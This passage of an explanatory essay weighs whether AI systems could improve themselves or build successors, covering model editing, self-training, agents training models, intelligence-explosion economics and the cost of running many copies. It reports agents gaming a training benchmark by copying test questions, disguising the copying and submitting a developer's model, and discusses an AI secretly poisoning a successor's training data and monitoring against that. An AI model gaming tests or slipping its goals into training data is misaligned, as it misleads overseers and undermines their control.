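The part in the first brackets is the gap between the desired value and the current one, and k*ᵀ is the key written as a row. Multiplying Δ by k* gives exactly the gap, so the edited matrix returns v*. But the edit also shifts the value for any other key k by the gap times (k*·k)/(k*·k*), which measures how much the two keys overlap. If the Louvre's key overlaps with the tower's by 10%, the Louvre's value shifts towards Rome by a tenth of the gap. ROME's full formula uses statistics about many other keys to reduce this side effect.

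ROME worked well for single facts. On a model called GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning always installed the new fact, but it also spoiled the answers to nearly 90% of the test questions about neighbouring subjects. ROME's edits still worked when the researchers rephrased the question, and they did much less harm to answers about neighbouring subjects. The edits worked best around the layers that tracing had identified, which the researchers took as evidence that they understood where and how the model stored facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) cast doubt on that interpretation. It reported surprising differences between where tracing locates a fact and where edits succeed, so an edit can evidently work even if the editor is wrong about the mechanism.

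When an edit changes a fact, the model should also update that fact's consequences. In one test in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), a ROME edit raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for applying the new fact elsewhere from 7 to only 17, and lowered its score for preserving unrelated knowledge from 57 to 23.

### What happens after thousands of edits

Small side effects add up. Suppose each edit shifts some unrelated value by 1% as much as a deliberate edit to that value would. If all the shifts point the same way, 100 edits will move the value as far as one deliberate edit. If they point in random directions, it will take about 10,000 edits.

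*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that repeated edits with ROME and similar methods damage a model in two phases. At first the model slowly forgets earlier edits and gets worse at other tasks. Then it abruptly breaks down and can no longer recall the edited facts, do useful work or accept new edits.

Newer methods remain effective through more edits. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that do not overlap with the keys of the knowledge it should preserve. With perfect information about those keys, this would protect the old facts completely. But *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that the method estimates the safe directions from a limited sample of keys, so each edit still slightly affects the old facts. In a medical test in *Beyond Memorization* (2025), models edited with AlphaEdit kept moderate accuracy after 100 updates, while the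 accuracy of models edited with a common form of lightweight fine-tuning fell to almost zero after 50 to 100.

The limit on edits is still low for an agent that learns every day. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit and an older method, MEMIT, both failed after 2,000 edits made one after another. An agent that edited in 50 new facts a day would reach that number in 40 days. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes long-run damage under the earlier methods as "largely unresolved" and introduces REVIVE, a method that does better by protecting the strongest patterns in the weights.

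Making all the edits at once works much better, and it remained effective with 10,000 facts. An agent could therefore keep a list of everything it had learned and apply the whole list to its original weights each time it added a fact. But it could also just look up the facts in that list. These methods can change what a model says about the Eiffel Tower, but they offer no obvious way to improve its skill at chemistry, because no single entry in the weights holds that skill.

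### Fine-tuning on lessons the model wrote

Fine-tuning doesn't require knowing which weights to change, because the training procedure adjusts them automatically, but someone still has to choose the training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) used a method called SEAL to train models to write their own training data.

In the main experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters read a short passage and wrote a list of statements that followed from it. A program fine-tuned a copy of the model on the list, then tested the copy on questions about the passage without the passage in its context. The lists that produced the best copies became examples for training the model to write better lists. The table shows the share of questions that the copies answered correctly after learning one passage or 200 passages together.

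| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's lists, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model learned almost nothing from the passage alone, so rewriting the material matters. After practice, this small model wrote better training material for itself than the much larger GPT-4.1 wrote for it. Even so, it got more than half the questions about the texts wrong. It could understand the same texts well when they were in its context, so saving a copy of the passage would have worked better.

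In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters chose from a menu of training settings and ways to vary the training examples before attempting visual puzzles. Its choices led to the right answer 72.5% of the time after SEAL training, up from 20% before. With no change to its weights, it solved none of the puzzles, and with a configuration designed by people, it solved all of them. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because this kind of training could solve them.

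SEAL is slow because testing each lesson the model writes for itself takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of training used 50 passages with five lessons each, which takes two or three hours if the tests run one at a time. The model also showed mild catastrophic forgetting, gradually losing earlier passages as it learned new ones.

The most serious limit is that people had to supply the questions and answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own while the passage is still in its context. This would let it learn from any text, but if it misread the passage, it could mark answers containing the same mistake as correct.

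### Agents that train other models

By 2026 agents could run a whole training project by themselves, though researchers have mostly tested them on training models much smaller than the ones the agents run on. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a base model with at most 4 billion parameters, one high-end chip and 10 hours. The agents had to find data, choose a method and train the model to do well on a particular test in an area such as mathematics, programming or health advice. *TrainExplorer* (2026) later repeated the exercise with newer agents.

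| Who trained the models | Average score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% | Rank and colleagues |
| Nobody, but with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | Rank and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | *TrainExplorer* |
| GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer | 39.0% | *TrainExplorer* |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% | Rank and colleagues |

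Scores rose fast in about a year, but part of the gain was easy to get. Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt fix much of that without any training. On narrow tasks, agents have trained models that outscore the developers' own versions. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's version. However, the agent only had to prepare the model for this test, while Google had trained its version for many tasks.

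The agents' main weakness was choosing what to try. *TrainExplorer* found that they tended to keep their first strategy and make small adjustments to it. They also changed the data and the training settings in the same experiment, so they could not tell which change had helped. The TrainExplorer software gives an agent a library of over 300 research papers and makes it change one component at a time. With the same model, GLM-5.2, this raised the score from 31.7% to 39.0%.

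Some agents cheated, as happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in the March 2026 version of the test, but an automatic judge flagged it 12 times in 84 runs for training on test questions or close copies of them. In one case it had renamed functions, which disguised the copying. After its own attempts failed, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model. An agent that upgraded itself by such methods would score better but gain little new ability.

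### Whether a model can observe its own workings

An agent might choose better changes if it could observe its own network's internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic tested whether Claude models could do this by planting known concepts in them. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the network's activity when a prompt mentioned the word and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then added the resulting pattern, which represented the concept, to the network's activity while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

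An answer counted as correct only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the thought from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials, even with the pattern at the best strength and in the best layer. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing injected. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

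The result depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognized the concept. The two best models date from 2025 and were the most capable tested, so newer models may well do better.

Even perfect scores on this test would be of limited use for self-editing, because reporting that "ocean" is active does not identify which of billions of weights cause a mistake. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had tried to fix its addition using its own mistaken account of how it adds, it would have looked for a carrying step that was not there.

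Instead of relying on introspection, an agent could study a copy of its weights with causal tracing and the other methods that researchers use. But it would then know only about as much as those researchers do.

### Compared with people

An experimenter can copy a network's weights, change the copy, test it and delete it if it got worse. A thousand such experiments can start from exactly the same state, and a failed one uses up only computing time. People can study, practise or drink coffee, but they cannot edit their neurons or return their brains to an earlier state.

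The third premise is therefore partly true. Networks are easy to change but hard to improve on purpose. Agents can already upgrade their own software by trial and error where a reliable test exists, though the best-documented case took weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Upgrading their own weights is harder. Some known methods add facts but gradually damage what else the network has learned, and the others need good training material and a reliable test. Experiments also cost more as networks grow, and the models behind leading agents are far larger than those in these studies.

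The comparison with a person's brain also somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because its competitors in this work are the engineers at AI companies. They can run the same experiments on the same networks, usually with more chips, and they already have permission to change the weights.

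## AI systems building more capable successors

AI companies usually get a better model by training a new one with better methods, more data or more chips, rather than by picking out weights to change in an existing one. An AI system could help with that work. The best-known argument for explosive progress in AI requires only that AI systems can help build more capable successors.

### Good's argument

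Good made the argument in a few sentences of the 1965 paper. Chalmers quotes them in *The Singularity* (2010) and adds a missing step, the fourth one here.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
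4. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it could design one better than itself.
5. The better machine could do the same, and so could its successors. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

The fourth step is weaker than it looks because Good's definition compares the machine with individuals, and no individual designed GPT-6 Astra. A machine that is better at design than any single person may still be worse at it than a company with thousands of staff, billions of dollars' worth of chips and years of experimental records.

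Chalmers's own version has three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers expects AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless something such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest intervenes. The last step depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

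If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as its first ancestor. But Chalmers admits that returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains would then total only about 21%, however many generations follow.

Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that Turing's fairly small advantage in design ability let him invent a computer, while the average person invents nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the first days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the comparison confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing but designed no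 computers. Thorstad seems right that one example can't support a claim about dozens of generations, but this doesn't show that the thesis is false.

### Research without a self-editing machine

Drexler (2019) pointed out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that Good's argument does not require a single machine that rewrites itself, although people often tell it that way. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Separate systems could do these tasks, and none would have to be good at everything. Drexler saw self-transforming agents as possible products of automated research, but thought they had no natural role in carrying it out. Combining all the necessary skills in one agent would only make the engineering harder.

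Central development also lets a developer pool data from many running copies, train an improved version, and test it before release. AI companies already work more or less this way.

The damage that repeated editing does to a network is therefore not an argument against an intelligence explosion. The open questions are how much each round of research achieves, how long it takes and what it costs.

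### When progress speeds up

Economists have a standard equation for technologies that improve through research. In Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it is the starting point for a model of AI research. Let A be the level of AI software, which means roughly how much useful work the software gets out of a given chip. Then:

growth rate of A = constant × (research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

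The number λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The number β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then once A has doubled, the same researchers improve the software half as fast in percentage terms.

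Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to A:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, A's percentage growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the rate falls, and if the two are equal, it stays constant.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought report by Eth and Davidson, shows both outcomes with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in the harder case, and one and a half times as many in the easier case.

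| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, harder case | Months | Papers needed, easier case | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

λ is 1 in both cases. Progress fizzles out in the harder case, where β is about 1.6. In the easier case, where β is about 0.6, the doublings come faster and faster, and their durations add up to eight months, at which point the model predicts infinite progress.

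Nobody expects AI progress to accelerate to infinity. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. It is more useful to ask how far AI progress would accelerate before something stopped it, so Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include the distance to the limits of software as a separate quantity in their model.

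Even if progress eventually fizzles, it could be fast at first. Forethought works through a case in which λ/β is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, but the software still improves about 30-fold within a year.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. An explosion requires a ratio above 1.

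Thorstad's main argument against an intelligence explosion is that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies, for example, produced over 40 approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also cites semiconductor research, whose productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

But the chip example also shows that the ratio can be high even when ideas get harder to find. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, or about 21 times over the period. Research effort had to grow about 18-fold to sustain this, which is only about four doublings. That gives around 5 doublings of capacity per doubling of research effort, and Forethought gives similar estimates of 5 to 7 for computing hardware. This did not lead to an explosion, because people did the research and better chips did not double the number of engineers.

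For AI software, the ratio is much closer to the threshold of 1. Tadepalli collects published central estimates, which range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and most of the uncertainty ranges include 1. The estimate for language models comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post from the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill put little trust in it because they measured research effort by counting published papers on language. That count leaves out computer vision research, which language models also draw on, and much of the work inside companies, which is never published.

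Better software can let AI do the same tasks with less computing power or do new tasks. The simple model treats these two gains as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year students would equal one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli's model separates them, and an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If AI needs less computing power but still can't do some essential task, progress is limited by how fast people can do it. If AI learns new tasks but needs as much computing power per task as before, the same chips have to cover more and more work.

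The resulting ratios are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for new tasks, and again both have to be above 1. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and 49% of them ended in an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are too noisy. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast AI is getting more efficient. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth ended in an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

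The higher of the two ratios may be too optimistic. It is based on measurements by the evaluation group METR of how long a task AI can complete, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* argues that METR's tasks leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success.

### Chips for experiments

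Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, but they also need computing power to test their ideas. A million AI researchers who couldn't run experiments might achieve little.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. They examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company will probably buy more computing power per employee. The percentage increase is called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, either input can largely replace the other. If it is zero, the two are used in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

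The answer depended on what Whitfill and Wu counted. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so clever researchers could make do with few chips. The elasticity fell to about zero when they instead counted experiments close to the size of the largest current models, which become more expensive as the models grow. In that case, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

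Neither result is strong. The data set has only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

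Ho and Whitfill also consider a case in between. They estimate that leading AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing power and one third on staff. In a common economic model where each input's effect depends on its share of spending, doubling the number of AI researchers on a fixed supply of chips would raise research effort by only 26%. This cuts the ratio for language models from 1.89 to about 0.63, which means a fizzle. The result is sensitive to the shares. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses figures for research across the whole economy, where labour accounts for about 70% of spending. With that share, the ratio would be about 1.3.

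Forethought suggests several ways to work around a shortage of chips. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which take less computing power. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments.

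This last point holds only for experiments of a fixed size. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, better software helps less, because companies use it to build larger models, which then require larger experiments. Whether small experiments are enough is probably the most important open question in this debate. Forethought lowered its best guess for λ/β from 1–4 to 0.5–2 once it assumed a fixed supply of chips.

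### Waiting for a training run

Adding researchers can speed up some research only so much. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it. Training a neural network also consists of steps that depend on earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs in parallel, but there is a limit to how much they can shorten each run.

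The standard equation leaves this out, since it allows unlimited progress in a day given enough researchers. In Trammell's model, an explosion also depends on how quickly people and AI systems find better ways to divide up research. If these methods improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual result holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If they improve even more slowly, progress becomes faster than before but does not keep accelerating. Nobody has measured which case applies.

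The training run is usually the longest step in building a new model. According to Forethought, pretraining one of the most powerful models can occupy large data centres for several months. If each generation took three months and was 10% more intelligent than the last, as in Chalmers's optimistic case, a hundredfold increase in intelligence would take about 12 years.

The gain per generation could be much larger than 10%, and the runs could get shorter. Forethought describes a company that makes training 30 times as efficient. It could use a factor of 10 to train a larger model and a factor of 3 to cut the run from two months to about 20 days. If every run is shorter than the last, training time delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it, though each model is smaller than it would be if the whole gain went into size.

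AI companies rarely publish the cost of a single training run, but their total spending indicates the scale. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This presumably includes the chips that serve customers, so no single model cost that much. By comparison, a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent rewrote its own software, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000 by its developers' estimate. Building a successor is far slower and more expensive than rewriting one's own code, but it can raise the abilities of the network itself.

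### What AI has contributed so far

AI already does some of the work of building new AI systems. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found better algorithms in 2025 and so cut the time needed to train a large language model by 1%, or a little less than a day on a three-month run.

AI contributes much more to programming. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that most of the people Clark meets at leading AI companies now write code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly also use AI to test and check it. In a later reply to a reader, Clark was confident that AI would keep getting better at engineering, but saw little evidence of it producing insights that change how a field thinks.

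*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let agents look for ways to improve a model's training. The agents found real improvements, but these were changes such as adjusting constants, and one only changed the random numbers that training starts from. This resembles PostTrainBench, where agents trained small models competently but were poor at choosing what to try.

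Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors judged the results and rejected both. Two cases are a small sample, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the same cases, makes the fair point that the usual benchmarks are limited to narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify.

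David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI answered the title question of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

AI companies' accounts differ on whether AI is speeding up its own development. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading figures in the industry believed machines were beginning to do so. In October, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In November, The News International reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's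 help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

Both of Google DeepMind's statements could be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research effort just to improve at a steady rate, and AI may be supplying much of that effort. Progress would then stay steady even with a large contribution from AI. Kavukcuoglu also has a commercial reason to stress that contribution. Neither statement includes an estimate of how much slower progress would have been without AI.

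AI systems have therefore already begun building better AI systems. In late 2026, AI does much of the programming, while people still make many of the decisions about which ideas are worth an expensive test. The evidence does not yet show the ever-faster progress that Good predicted, but it does not rule out such progress once AI can make those decisions too.

### Whether an AI would want a successor

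Good's argument shows at most that a machine could build a better one. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was a lack of motivation, either in people or the machines. An AI might be intelligent enough to realize that creating a successor is not in its interest.

The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI systems may not want to improve themselves. Suppose an AI has a goal of its own, and nobody knows how to check what a newly trained network will pursue. If the AI builds a more capable successor with a different goal, it may lose control to that successor, just as people fear losing control to AI. The AI therefore has a reason to wait until it can verify the successor's goals.

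The strength of this reason depends on the alternatives. Suppose an AI gives itself a 20% chance of reaching its goal alone. A successor with the same goal would have a 90% chance of reaching it, and one with a different goal would have no chance. Building a successor therefore improves the AI's odds if the goal has more than a 22% chance of carrying over (0.2 divided by 0.9), so even a cautious AI might build one when the goal could easily fail to carry over. If a company is about to replace the AI anyway, its chance of succeeding alone falls towards zero, and it has little to lose by building a successor.

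Chalmers also discusses the reply that a single AI that greatly values creating better AI would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. This is plausible if that AI comes first. If other AIs already exist, they might stop it for the same reason Salib gives for AIs to avoid building more capable successors.

Drexler's account of automated research raises a more basic doubt about whether motivation matters. If separate systems write code, run experiments and design chips because people ask them to, and a company decides to train the result, a successor can emerge without any of those systems wanting one. Today's models already help build their replacements at people's request, so reluctance among AI systems can't be relied on to slow the process.

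An AI that cared about its successor's goals could help honestly, refuse, or do the work while trying to pass on its own goals, for example by slipping suitable examples into the training data. Forethought recommends monitoring to stop AI from "poisoning" later development in this way. Such monitoring would become harder as AI took over more of the research, because people would read a smaller share of the code and data that went into each new model.

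## The cost of running copies

Training a successor can take months, but anyone with access to the finished weights can copy them in minutes at almost no cost. The fourth premise, cheap copying, also requires a computer to run the copy, because a file of weights does nothing on its own. Running it takes some of the most expensive chips in the world, although thousands of instances can share them.

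### A file and a running copy

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Transferring it takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection between two data centres, or most of a day over a 100-megabit home connection. The copy is exact, so it has every skill of the original, and the classic lists of machine advantages were entirely right about this.

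Running the model is harder because the chips must reread much of the file to generate each new token. A disk that reads five gigabytes a second would take more than three minutes to read a terabyte, so the weights have to be in fast memory attached to the chips. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of this memory, or about 186 gigabytes per chip, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). A one-terabyte model therefore takes up most of the memory of six chips. Epoch AI puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, so six probably cost a few hundred thousand.

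A second instance can run on the same six chips as the first, because it uses the weights already in memory and adds only its own context and its share of the calculations. The next few hundred copies therefore each cost far less than the first one on new hardware.

### How instances share the chips

When a model writes for a single user, the chips spend most of their time moving weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. With batching, the chips can use each portion of the weights for many instances before fetching the next, which is why AI companies can sell access so cheaply.

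Epoch AI works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 500 gigabytes. A GB200 rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so it reads all the weights in just under a millisecond. A rack running one instance could therefore generate about 1,150 tokens a second. Each additional instance with a context of about 8,500 tokens adds about 280 megabytes to read, which takes only half a microsecond.

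Eventually arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. If every instance reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000, the time the rack needs to serve B instances is roughly:

time = whichever is longer, 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds (moving data) or 1.5 × B milliseconds (arithmetic)

The table follows from this formula.

| Instances on one rack | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
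| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 330 | 667,000 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 667,000 |

Going from one copy to 870 on the same rack slows each copy by a third but raises total output almost 600-fold. Beyond 870, doubling the number of copies halves the speed of each. The rack can run 870 fast copies or 10,000 slow ones, so a claim about the number of copies means little unless it also gives their speed.

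Hardware does not reach these theoretical speeds. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 measured runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5, allowed for a common technique that speeds up text generation, and estimated about 400,000 tokens a second per rack. That is enough for roughly 8,000 instances at 50 tokens a second each.

Long contexts greatly reduce the number of instances a rack can run. Batched instances share each read of the weights, but each has its own key-value cache for the text so far, which must be read separately. Kimi's cache is compact, at about 35 kilobytes per token, but a 128,000-token context still takes up 4.5 gigabytes. With about 110 such instances, the rack has to read as much cache as weights to generate one token for each instance.

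Epoch AI applied the calculation to all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Those chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input. At 50 tokens a second per instance, that is enough for 400 million instances in the first case and 10 million in the second. The drop would probably be smaller for an agent that keeps its cache between steps and so avoids reprocessing the same text. Still, agents in the middle of long plans, which matter most to a takeover argument, tend to have long contexts and so are among the copies that need the most computing power.

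### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions

The best-known estimate of how many copies might exist is in a footnote to Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky. It imagines that around 2036 somebody trains a single system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training takes 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second:

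10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computation used to train one model could run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts this at 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. This number could grow, because the copies could earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the same chips.

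The number is so large because a model processes an enormous amount of text in training, while a running copy writes only a little at a time. The number also depends on how long training took, which the calculation leaves out. Hardware that finished training in 100 days could run about 1.2 billion copies at once, while hardware that took three years could run about 100 million.

Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. With the central estimate, the computing power used for the same training run would be enough for only about 30 million copy-years. Karnofsky notes that using the report's central assumptions throughout would give more copies, presumably because those assumptions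 include a much larger training run.

The objection that nobody could afford such a training run has become less persuasive. At 2021 prices, a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³⁰ would have cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's annual output. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued until 2036, the cost would fall about 180-fold, to roughly $56 billion, though thirteen years is a long time for a trend to last. Anthropic alone was already spending on computing power and infrastructure at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in late 2026.

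The hardware also probably would not be available once training ended. A company or government with the first human-level system would expect rivals to catch up within a year or two, so it might use the chips to train a better system or do military research before running hundreds of millions of general-purpose workers.

Even with the chips available, the owner would need to find work for the copies. A manager who suddenly got a million new employees would struggle to assign them all work, though AI managers might help. Extra copies also couldn't speed up some work, such as testing a new drug in patients. These are good reasons to doubt that 300 million copies would be as productive as 300 million experienced people in existing jobs, but they don't reduce the number of copies the hardware could run.

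### The sum with today's models

The same calculation works for current systems, using round numbers of about the right size. Suppose training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Suppose the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token, which takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, and each instance generates 50 tokens a second.

- Hardware: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
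- One instance: 50 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 10¹³ operations a second
- Instances: 5.8 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹³ ≈ 5.8 million

This is about 200 times fewer instances than Karnofsky's calculation gives for 100 days of training, because the training run is 2,000 times smaller but each instance needs only a tenth of the computing power he assumed.

The true number is probably lower than 5.8 million because memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can move data from memory, limits inference more than training. In training, the whole text is already available, so the chips can process thousands of tokens together and do arithmetic almost continuously. In inference, the model generates each token from the ones before it, and the chips are idle much of the time while weights and caches load. In an October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI assumed that inference achieves only 5–30% of the chips' theoretical speed. If training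 had run at 40% of that speed and inference ran at 10%, the 5.8 million would fall to about 1.4 million.

Because of this bottleneck, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by arithmetic speed. Newer chips look much better on this measure. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. An estimate based on arithmetic speed alone is therefore likely to overstate how many instances can run today but understate how fast that number is growing.

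### Counting workers and counting agents

Epoch AI has published two estimates of the size of the AI workforce, a year apart. They measure different things, and the table lists them alongside Karnofsky's.

| Estimate | Hardware | What counts as one | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, 2022 | Enough to repeat one future training run | A human-level copy running for a year | Several hundred million |
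| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for inference | The output of one human worker | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips shipped worldwide from 2025 through 2027 | One nonstop session of a leading model | 33–171 million |

For the 2025 estimate, Epoch AI first worked out how many tokens OpenAI's models produced each day. It calculated this once from the company's chips and once from the number of ChatGPT messages, and settled on about 19 trillion. It then divided that figure by the number of tokens a person processes in a working day.

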